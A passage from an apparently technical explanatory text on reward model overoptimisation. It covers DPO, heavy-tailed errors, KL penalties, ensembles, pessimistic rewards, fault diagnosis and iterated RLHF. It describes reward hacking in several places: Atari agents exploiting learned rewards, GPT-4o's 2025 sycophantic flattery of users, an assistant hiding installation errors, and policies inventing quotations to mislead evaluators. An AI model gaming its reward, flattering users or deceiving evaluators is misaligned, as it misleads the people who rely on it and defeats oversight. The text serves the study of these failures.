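DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the fall in its win rate at large KL divergences, described earlier, is also a form of overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, each with seven values of β. As the KL divergence grew, GPT-4's ratings of the summaries first improved and then declined. With a small β, policies often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results.

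Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the loss function, which often has many equally good solutions. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons between A and B, with each winning once. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the trained policy could minimise the loss by writing each half the time. It could also do so by almost always writing C, which appears in neither comparison, as long as A and B remain equally likely. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods moved probability to sequences that were not in the data.

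In two-stage RLHF, a reward model can also give C an arbitrary score, but the policy then generates C, so a developer can see the score and penalise C. DPO never generates C during training. A developer can't detect the problem from DPO's loss either, because the loss had little relationship to summary quality in these experiments.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits the damage only if large overestimates are rare enough under the reference policy. Write u for the error r̂ − r*. A standard inequality from information theory states that, for any t > 0,

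E_π̂[u] ≤ (KL(π̂ ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀[exp(t·u)]) / t.

In the first odd-output example, with β = 0.5 and t = 1, the KL divergence is 5.7 and the logarithm is 1.2. Their sum, 6.9, again equals the average overestimate. If the errors under the reference policy are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the best choice of t limits the overestimate to s√(2·KL). For example, the limit is 2 points when s = 0.5 and the KL divergence is 8.

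An error is heavy-tailed if large values become rare so slowly that the average of exp(t·u) is infinite for every t. The inequality then sets no limit at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in this case some policies earn an arbitrarily high learned reward with a KL divergence close to zero. (The name refers to Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

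The proof uses a policy that makes a few extreme outputs slightly more common. The table shows this for two invented error distributions. In each row, the policy raises the probability of outputs with errors above t to 10/t, which increases its average score by about 10 points or more.

| Errors above | Probability after training | KL divergence if the original probability was 1/t³ | KL divergence if it was e^(−t) |
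|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light-tailed distribution in the last column, gaining 10 points always requires a KL divergence of about 10. With the heavy-tailed one, the divergence shrinks towards zero as the policy relies on rarer and more extreme outputs. In the last row, the policy writes the same outputs as the reference policy 99.999% of the time, so it is hardly more useful, but its score is at least 10 points higher. Increasing β doesn't help, because β multiplies a divergence that can be arbitrarily small.

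The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model, and most of the results were consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average and was extremely improbable. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would add about 0.02 points to the average score and 13 to the KL divergence. Stronger search methods might find worse cases, and future rewards could be heavy-tailed, as profits from trading are known to be.

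If errors are light-tailed and independent of the intended reward, the intended reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that outputs can be arbitrarily good. The gold-model experiments showed a decline, however, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors there probably depended on quality. In their example of how such dependence does harm, the intended reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is exactly right about outputs worth more than 1 or less than −1, and its errors on the rest have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. It is therefore right on average at every level of quality. But an output that scores above 6 is about a million times more likely to be a mediocre one with a large error than an excellent one, so strong selection yields mostly mediocre outputs.

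### Weak optimisers can hide bad reward models

In the table with the good and odd outputs, a developer who trains at β = 2 can hardly tell the flawed reward model from a correct one, because training with either yields an intended reward of 0.29. At β = 0.5, the correct model yields 0.65 and the flawed one −2.13. A stronger optimiser reduces the shortfall part of regret but may increase the overestimate part by more.

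Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate the highest reward that any policy could earn at a given KL divergence. In their experiments on safety and summarisation, best-of-n sampling came close to this limit, while PPO, DPO and GRPO fell well short of it. A developer might therefore approve a reward model because PPO improves the policy, then see quality fall after switching to an algorithm that gets closer to the limit.

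KL divergence isn't a reliable measure of how strongly a method optimises. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. The methods' results were much more similar when compared at equal proxy scores. A KL limit that was safe with one algorithm may therefore be too loose for another.

A larger policy isn't necessarily a stronger optimiser. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tested only these two sizes, and they warn that more capable systems might deliberately manipulate the reward model, so the pattern might not hold for them.

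### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty's protection against reward errors depends on the reward model being accurate near the reference policy and on its errors growing slowly enough with distance from that policy. The penalty grows with the logarithm of a change in probability, whereas the damage grows with the change itself. In the first odd-output example at β = 0.5, making the odd output about 6,900 times as likely raises the score by 3.4 points and adds a penalty of only 2.9.

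*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization (2024)* replaces DPO's penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio. The odd-output policy has a KL divergence of 5.7 but a chi-squared divergence of about 4,700, so even a small penalty weight would rule it out. With a suitable β, the main term in the method's regret bound is proportional to ε√C, where ε is the fitting error and C measures how well the data cover the best policy. This term no longer depends on how well the data cover the trained policy.

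In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score but not its gold score. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings, but it suggests that the penalty helps mainly by limiting how far the policy moves and doesn't direct training towards better outputs.

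Early stopping avoids the decline if developers can tell when it begins. The learned reward can't show this, because it keeps rising. Developers could set a limit on the KL divergence in advance, and the 2026 scaling law suggests raising that limit with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But the law doesn't give the exact limit for a new model, so developers would first have to measure a few peaks.

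Another option is to predict the change before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, for the optimal policy at a given β, the change in average intended reward is

Cov_π₀(r*, exp(r̂/β) / Z),

where Cov_π₀ is the covariance over the reference policy's outputs. A developer could sample outputs from the reference policy, have a trusted judge score them, and calculate the values of β at which the intended reward would start to fall. But the estimate can't include outputs missing from the sample. In the odd-output example, 2,000 samples would probably contain no odd output, and the forecast would be that training does no harm.

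Developers can also monitor a policy's internal activations during training for signs that it is exploiting the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that these activations differed clearly between normal responses and ones that exploited the reward model. Its illustration compares only eight responses of each kind, so it is not strong evidence that a detector based on these activations would recognise a new exploit.

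### Ensembles of reward models

Several reward models fitted to the same comparisons tend to agree about familiar outputs and may disagree about unfamiliar ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine their scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose five reward models give an ordinary answer 1 point each and give an odd one 9, 1, 0, 0 and 0.

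| | Ordinary answer | Odd answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1 | −4.2 |

The odd answer still ranks higher by the mean because of one faulty model, while the ordinary answer ranks higher under the two cautious rules. If all five models gave the odd answer 9 points, it would rank higher under every rule.

The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and the proxies had up to 1.3 billion. In some experiments, the researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Each ensemble contained five proxies that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. With best-of-n sampling and proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The cautious rules for combining the proxies' scores showed no overoptimisation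 in these tests, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

PPO still overoptimised against the cautious ensembles, though less than against a single reward model. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the overoptimisation without notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from the reference policy before reward errors degraded its performance.

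Ensembles can't correct errors that all their members share. Suppose each reward model's error has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, averaging five models reduces this to 0.45. If half of the variance is common to all the models, averaging five reduces it only to 0.77, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.71. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when the errors are unbiased, training a policy on a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the intended reward, but the policy can still exploit shared errors.

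Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such shared errors in practice. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single models. Neither kind fully prevented policies from exploiting reward errors, because all the members sometimes made similar mistakes. Separate pretraining runs are also much more expensive. Even ordinary ensembles need additional memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate the uncertainty of a single reward model with less of both.

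### Pessimistic rewards

The cautious ensemble rules are forms of pessimism, which scores an output at the low end of the range consistent with the data. If the pessimistic reward never exceeds the intended reward, it can't overestimate the trained policy's outputs. The regret is then at most the amount by which it underestimates the best policy's outputs, plus the optimiser's shortfall. This is why Zhu and colleagues' guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

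The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues considers the set of all rewards that fit the comparisons almost as well as the fitted reward. Like the robust methods described earlier, it chooses the policy that does best under the worst case in this set. In the task where the usual method had a regret of at least 0.1, the regret of the pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The set has a simple form for a linear reward but not for a large neural network. They suggest that the regularisation used for InstructGPT approximates pessimism, because it keeps the policy near outputs that the data cover.

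Pessimism also penalises unfamiliar outputs that are better than anything in the data. Suppose a familiar answer is worth 1, and an unusual one is worth 3 but its estimate is uncertain by 4 points either way. A pessimistic reward model that estimates both values correctly would score the unusual answer at −1, below the familiar answer, which is actually 2 points worse. The developer can avoid this loss only by reducing the uncertainty, for example by having people judge more answers like the unusual one.

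Capping the score is cruder but needs no estimate of uncertainty. In the example with good and odd outputs, a cap of 1 would reduce the odd output's share at β = 0.5 from 49% to 0.03% and raise the intended reward from −2.13 to 0.65. The cap works here because no output has an intended reward above 1. Kwa and colleagues point out that capped rewards would give a trading system no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

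*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)*, a survey of these remedies, concludes that developers need to both limit how far the policy moves and change the reward. A KL limit doesn't repair an unreliable reward, and a modified reward may still fail under strong enough optimisation. The PPO experiments with ensembles support this advice, since neither a cautious ensemble nor a small KL penalty was enough on its own. But those experiments used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and another model's scores in place of human judgement, so they don't show how well the combination would work for a much larger policy trained on human judgement.

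## Telling which stage is at fault

When a trained model writes bad answers, its developer has to decide whether to fix the comparisons, the reward model or the policy training. Two-stage RLHF helps because the developer can check how the reward model scores the bad answers and then ask people to judge the same answers again. DPO's implicit reward is much less useful for this because its average over the policy's own answers always equals β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, whether the answers are good or bad.

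### Four faults and their signs

The feedback may be wrong because people's choices didn't reflect what they wanted. The reward model may fit good feedback poorly, so it incorrectly scores the answers the policy now produces. The optimiser may fail to raise the score. Or the policy may generalise badly, scoring well on the training prompts but not on others.

Suppose the reward model scores every answer from the new policy 2 points above the reference policy's answer. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that labellers will prefer the new answer 88% of the time. The invented figures below show how each fault would change these numbers. People judge answers to new prompts, and the careful reviewers have more time and information than the usual labellers.

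| Fault | Score gain on training prompts | Score gain on new prompts | Usual labellers prefer new answer | Careful reviewers prefer new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 88% |
| Wrong feedback | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 40% |
| Misfitted reward model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 40% | 40% |
| Failed optimiser | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52% | 52% |
| Poor generalisation | 2.0 | 0.1 | 52% | 52% |

New judgements from the usual labellers can reveal that a reward model fits their feedback badly, because they will contradict its scores, but they can't reveal that the feedback itself was wrong. Labellers who overlooked a false claim in the original comparisons will probably overlook it again.

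A small gain in score doesn't prove that the optimiser failed, since the KL penalty may have ruled out a larger one. Best-of-n sampling provides a check. Suppose the best of 16 answers from the reference policy scores 1.5 points above the average answer, while training gained only 0.1. Choosing the best of 16 gives a KL divergence of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84. If the penalty coefficient β is below about 0.76, best-of-16 sampling beats the trained policy even after the penalty, so the optimiser fell short of what the penalty allowed.

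### Atari games with a known score

Ibarz and colleagues could separate the faults in their Atari experiments because the game score served as the intended reward. They list four possible causes of a low score: the reward model fits its data badly, the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, the annotator makes mistakes, or the annotator wants something other than a high score. The last two are forms of wrong feedback. Poor generalisation isn't on the list because the agents played the same games in training and testing.

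The researchers had a program make the comparisons from the game score to rule out the annotator as the cause of a failure. They checked the reward model with the plots mentioned earlier, which compare learned and real reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. A perfect reward model would put every point on a straight line. In Q*bert, the model trained on human comparisons missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but it matched the real score well over 1,000 steps.

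The reward model's training loss was a poor guide to its quality. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times the lowest value that the labels allowed, yet the agent played well. Points in Enduro build up continuously with the car's speed, so nearly identical clips often differ by a point. The reward model missed these differences but learned to recognise crashes, which matter much more.

In Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, human comparisons gave clearly worse results than the program's. The human annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons, so the researchers added random errors to the program's labels to measure the effect. Errors at those rates did little harm in most games, which suggests that the annotators in Pong and Breakout were judging by something other than the score. They had favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, and the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile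 to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. Random errors did harm results in Montezuma's Revenge, but the annotator had also penalised deaths, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive.

Training the same algorithm on the real score shows how much of a shortfall is due to the optimiser.

| Game | Trained on learned reward | Trained on real score | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
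| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent remained far behind the human even when trained on the real score, so a better reward model would have helped only a little. In Hero, training on the real score instead of the learned reward tripled the result. The comparison is rough, because the learned rewards came from feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. The set-up also hid the end of each game from the agent, and Ibarz and colleagues partly blame this for the result in Seaquest, where the agent never learned to surface its submarine.

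### Retraining a fresh policy

People's corrections during joint training can hide a reward model's faults. To find them, a developer can freeze the finished reward model and train a new policy on it from scratch. When Ibarz and colleagues did this, the new policies did not do significantly better than joint training on any game, even though they had the finished reward model from the start. They did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

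McKinney and colleagues studied the cause with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They generated 2,000 comparisons from a known reward and trained the original policy for between 1 million and 8 million steps while the reward model was learning. Longer training improved the original policy but worsened new policies trained on the finished reward model. With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips in the comparisons showed good running. The researchers suspect that the reward model therefore learned little about how to get from bad running to good, which a new policy has to learn first.

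They also built a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely went into the outer room, so the comparisons hardly constrained the learned reward there. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the original and almost as many earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policy performed about the same in both cases, so watching it would not have revealed the difference between the reward models.

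A successful retraining suggests that the reward is sound, but only for the kind of policy and length of training that the developer tried. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a new policy for glucose monitoring got worse when it trained on the repaired reward for much longer than the repair had taken. McKinney and colleagues could also measure their new policies against a known reward. A chatbot developer would need people to judge the new policy's answers, and would also have to pay for a second training run.

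### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Because policy training is expensive, developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the chosen answer higher. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn stood in for the intended reward while the other nine served as imperfect reward models, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated

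(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π_s) − J(π₀)),

where J is the average stand-in reward, π is the policy trained on the imperfect reward model and π_s is the policy trained on the stand-in itself. This is the share of the achievable improvement that the imperfect model delivered. (The paper uses it as a measure of regret, although it rises as the policy gets better.)

The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy accounts for about 41% of the variation in PPO's results. Even that probably overstates how well accuracy predicts PPO's results, because the ten reward models shared a starting network and differed mainly in how many labels were wrong. Testing accuracy on answers from the policy's own starting model didn't consistently help. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised PPO's rank correlation from 0.64 to at most 0.69, but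 gave no significant advantage for PPO when the number of human comparisons stayed the same.

Accuracy would be a better guide if all errors were random noise. Let s be the share of each gain in score that is real, which the earlier formula gives for normally distributed rewards and noise. The relationship that Wen and colleagues derive then simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − arccos(√s) / 180°.

At 75% accuracy, half of each gain would be real, and at 90%, about nine tenths. The measurements included clear exceptions. One stand-in's reward hardly fell, however strong the selection for the imperfect models' scores, while another's fell noticeably for nearly all of those models, even at similar accuracy. Accuracy measures how often a model is wrong, but not whether its mistakes form a pattern that a policy can exploit.

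Public benchmarks measure reward models' accuracy on varied prompts, and they have a mixed record of predicting downstream results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies. Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to predict downstream results better. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling.

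The PPO results were different. Three of the 17 reward models in the PPO experiments were deliberately trained on reversed preferences. They scored 42, 22 and 6 on the benchmark, and their policies averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 on the nine tasks, so the benchmark can identify a terrible reward model. Nine other reward models, which matched the policy's lineage and training prompts, scored between 49.8 and 68.7, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Without the three bad models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72, mainly because of the high-scoring but mismatched reward models described earlier.

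In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two language models that write out their reasons before choosing the better answer.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct HelpSteer3 choices with unsound reasons | 40.0% | 59.0% |

Each then served as the reward model for the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to unsound reasons. In their example, a judge correctly prefers a comforting reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply has bullet points. A policy can earn reward from that judge by adding bullet points without becoming any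 kinder. Ordinary training on correct choices raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 to 75.5%, but also raised its share of unsound reasons to 46.9%. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and decided which reasons were sound, and a written reason may not be what determined the choice. Still, the two runs show that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can lead to opposite outcomes.

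In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, training four language models with each of 13 reward models and using another reward model as the intended reward. They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a mistake when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since training doesn't usually make such answers more likely. This version predicted the results better in most cases, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a significantly higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks have. It may predict results better for personalised systems, but it still measures accuracy in a way that doesn't depend on the policy being trained.

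### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts PPO results, partly because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, while PPO also depends on how far apart their scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

Suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both are perfectly accurate, but the reward variance is 0.25 with the first model and 0.0001 with the second. Each small update changes the policy in proportion to the gap between the scores, so without a KL penalty the policy needs 50 times as many updates to reach 90% good answers with the second model. The general theorem of Razin and colleagues, described earlier, guarantees only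 that the minimum time grows 14-fold, so the real delay can be considerably longer.

Multiplying every score by 50 would solve the problem in this example, but it wouldn't help with a reward model that already spreads its scores widely over answers the policy never writes.

In an experiment with six reward models, Razin and colleagues measured how much the intended reward rose after one pass through the data. This increase had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, because one of the six was the perfectly accurate model with compressed scores. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the increase, at 0.94. Early in training, the policy improved faster with some of the imperfect reward models than with the intended reward, which had a variance of 0.26,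 compared with up to 0.63 for the imperfect models.

Shang and colleagues describe another way for correct scores to slow learning. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the remaining answers −1, and the policy writes them 1%, 30% and 69% of the time. Its average reward is −0.44. In the simple policies that Shang and colleagues analyse, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, which determines its probability. Training raises an answer's logit at the rate

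π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

This gives 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre answer's logit initially rises 26 times as fast. Once the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and learning nearly stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this slowdown can last arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 would help, because the policy would no longer get stuck on it.

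A similar effect appeared when a small Qwen model was trained to satisfy two constraints on its answers, such as starting with a verb. When the model got half a point for each constraint, it sometimes learned only the easier one, whereas rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

Nearly equal scores and mediocre traps can both look like a failed optimiser, because the reward-model score barely rises or stops rising. Before replacing the optimiser, a developer can sample answers from the policy and check how widely their scores vary, which needs no human judgement. A mediocre trap is harder to spot this way, because a policy that writes the same mediocre answer every time also gets scores that vary little.

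### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including ones to memory, data freshness and the use of user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

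Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the primary signal puts a candid answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference 0.4 points towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.6 after any single change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after all three.

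The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in A/B tests, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

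This looks most like the pattern for wrong feedback, in which the usual judges approve and careful reviewers have doubts. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so they were likely to share its bias. Neither account gives reward-model scores or the results of retraining without each change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings themselves, from the weight they received, or from the other changes.

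### Diagnoses that need the intended reward

Ibarz and colleagues used the game score to plot learned reward against real reward, to generate error-free comparisons and to see how far the optimiser could get with a perfect reward. Without such a score, a chatbot developer can do none of these things. Wen, Razin and Shang and their colleagues avoided the problem by using another reward model in place of the intended reward. Like the gold-model experiments, their studies therefore can't detect wrong feedback.

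Without the intended reward, a developer also can't calculate regret, and so can't rule out a much better policy even when labellers approve of the current one and the reward model scores it highly. The developer also can't reliably tell whether a labeller made a mistake or had a different aim. Asking people to repeat their comparisons reveals inconsistency, but it wouldn't reveal a problem if the Pong annotators had favoured hitting the ball every time.

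Careful reviewers are the nearest substitute, but their judgements are still feedback and can be wrong too. Sometimes a developer can check the result without relying on human judgement. In the earlier example of an assistant that hides installation errors, testing whether the software runs would expose the fault even if the log looked convincing. If a chatbot advises someone to leave a job, nobody can check that day whether the advice was good, so a thumbs-up records only how it sounded.

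## How the policy changes what the reward model learns

Errors in the reward model become errors in the policy, but the policy also affects what the reward model learns. The reward model is trained on people's judgments of outputs from some policy, so it tends to be accurate on outputs that policy produces often and unreliable on the rest.

### Feedback collected in advance

If developers collect every comparison before policy training starts, the reward model learns mainly about the reference policy's outputs. Training then moves the policy towards outputs that nobody judged, which causes distribution shift, a change in the kind of input the reward model has to handle. Poor coverage is part of the problem, but *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the reference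 policy's outputs may not be enough.

Suppose a summary is worth 3 points at 200 or 400 words and nothing at 100 or 500. The reference policy writes 100 and 200 words 45% of the time each, and 400 and 500 words 5% of the time each. The reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for every extra 100 words, so it can't match these values. However many comparisons of these summaries it learns from, the best fit adds 0.38 points per 100 words, because most comparisons with a clear winner are between short summaries, where longer is better. Policy optimisation then favours 500 words, which is worth nothing. If the reference policy had instead written 400 and 500 words 45% of the time each, and 100 and 200 words 5% of the time each, the best fit would subtract 0.38 points.

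The cause is misspecification. A reward model that could give each length its own score would learn all four values from unlimited comparisons, even though long summaries are rare. Ackermann and colleagues assume that real reward models generally can't represent human judgement exactly. If so, the best reward model for the reference policy's outputs is usually not the best one for those of the policy being trained.

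Christiano and colleagues tested this arrangement by collecting all their comparisons at the beginning of training. A program made the comparisons from the real reward, so labelling mistakes can't explain the results. The agents did poorly. Their reward models had captured only part of the real reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The early clips probably showed many lost points and few scored ones, because an untrained agent seldom wins a rally.

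In the normal method, people made comparisons throughout training, but less and less often. The rate was inversely proportional to the number of steps so far, so they made as many comparisons between 1 and 2 million steps as between 2 and 4 million.

### Feedback collected during training

Comparing the current policy's outputs exposes the reward model's overestimates, because the policy learns to write outputs that the model overrates. It doesn't expose underestimates in the same way, because the policy stops writing outputs that the model underrates.

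Suppose answer A is ordinary and worth 0, B is excellent and worth 1, and C is bad and worth −1. The reference policy writes A 98% of the time, B 1% and C 1%. In each of three rounds, people compare 100 pairs of answers from the latest policy. Developers then refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far and train the policy again, starting from the reference policy, with β = 0.25. About two of the first 100 comparisons include B and about two include C. People happen to choose the worse answer in these, and the reward model scores B at −1 and C at 1.

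| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected comparisons of B with another answer | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Expected comparisons of C with another answer | 2 | 46 | 0.04 |
| Learned reward for B (intended: 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Learned reward for C (intended: −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Share of B after training | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Share of C after training | 36% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
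| Average intended reward after training | −0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two errors were equally large, but only the one about C gets corrected. After the first round, the policy writes C so often that people compare it with A about 46 times and mostly reject it. They almost never see B again, and from the third round on it would turn up in about one comparison in 2,700. With the right reward, the policy would write B 36% of the time and earn 0.36 on average. Testing the reward model on the policy's own answers wouldn't reveal the error about B, because the reward model is right about nearly everything the policy now writes.

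B's share falls further if each round continues from the previous policy and the KL penalty measures distance from that policy. By the end of the third round, it is about one answer in 16 million. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues guarded against such early mistakes by training the reward model for 200 passes on clips from an untrained agent before policy training began. They did this to make it less likely that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy.

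### What repeated rounds achieve

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds of comparisons, reward learning and policy optimisation. Each round added comparisons of new answers to 1,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for people, and the main reward models had 70 million parameters. Almost every result is an average over eight runs.

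New comparisons helped most when the policy moved far from where it started. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergences with every method the researchers tried for combining the data. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. By the last round, that reward model was trained on four times as much data as the first one, which accounts for some of its advantage. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did much better than the first, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

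The starting point for each round's policy training also mattered. Starting again from the original policy was the most reliable choice, although it discards the earlier policy training. When training continued from the latest policy, policies that had overoptimised in an early round did not recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to outputs becoming less varied over a long run. Starting from a mixture of the old and new policies' weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover.

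Reward models also go out of date in deployed products. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production over many rounds, tested reward models on batches of preferences collected after their training data. The reward models predicted 55% to 60% of choices correctly in static chats and 50% to 55% in interactive ones, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a batch to the training data improved accuracy on that batch but hardly changed it on earlier ones. The policy may not be the only cause, because the users and topics can also change between batches.

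### Outputs that mislead evaluators

New comparisons help only if people judge the new outputs well. People who see only part of what happened can prefer the wrong output, and a policy trained on their choices may learn to produce outputs that they misjudge more often.

Suppose people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 60% of the time, so the reward model scores the correct answer 0.41 points higher. The policy then learns to support wrong answers with invented quotations, and people prefer these wrong answers to the correct one 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to the new comparisons scores them 0.85 points above the correct answer, and more comparisons of the same kind will only confirm that ranking. This can happen even if the policy has no incentive to steer reward learning, because each round of training makes whatever the last round's evaluators liked more common.

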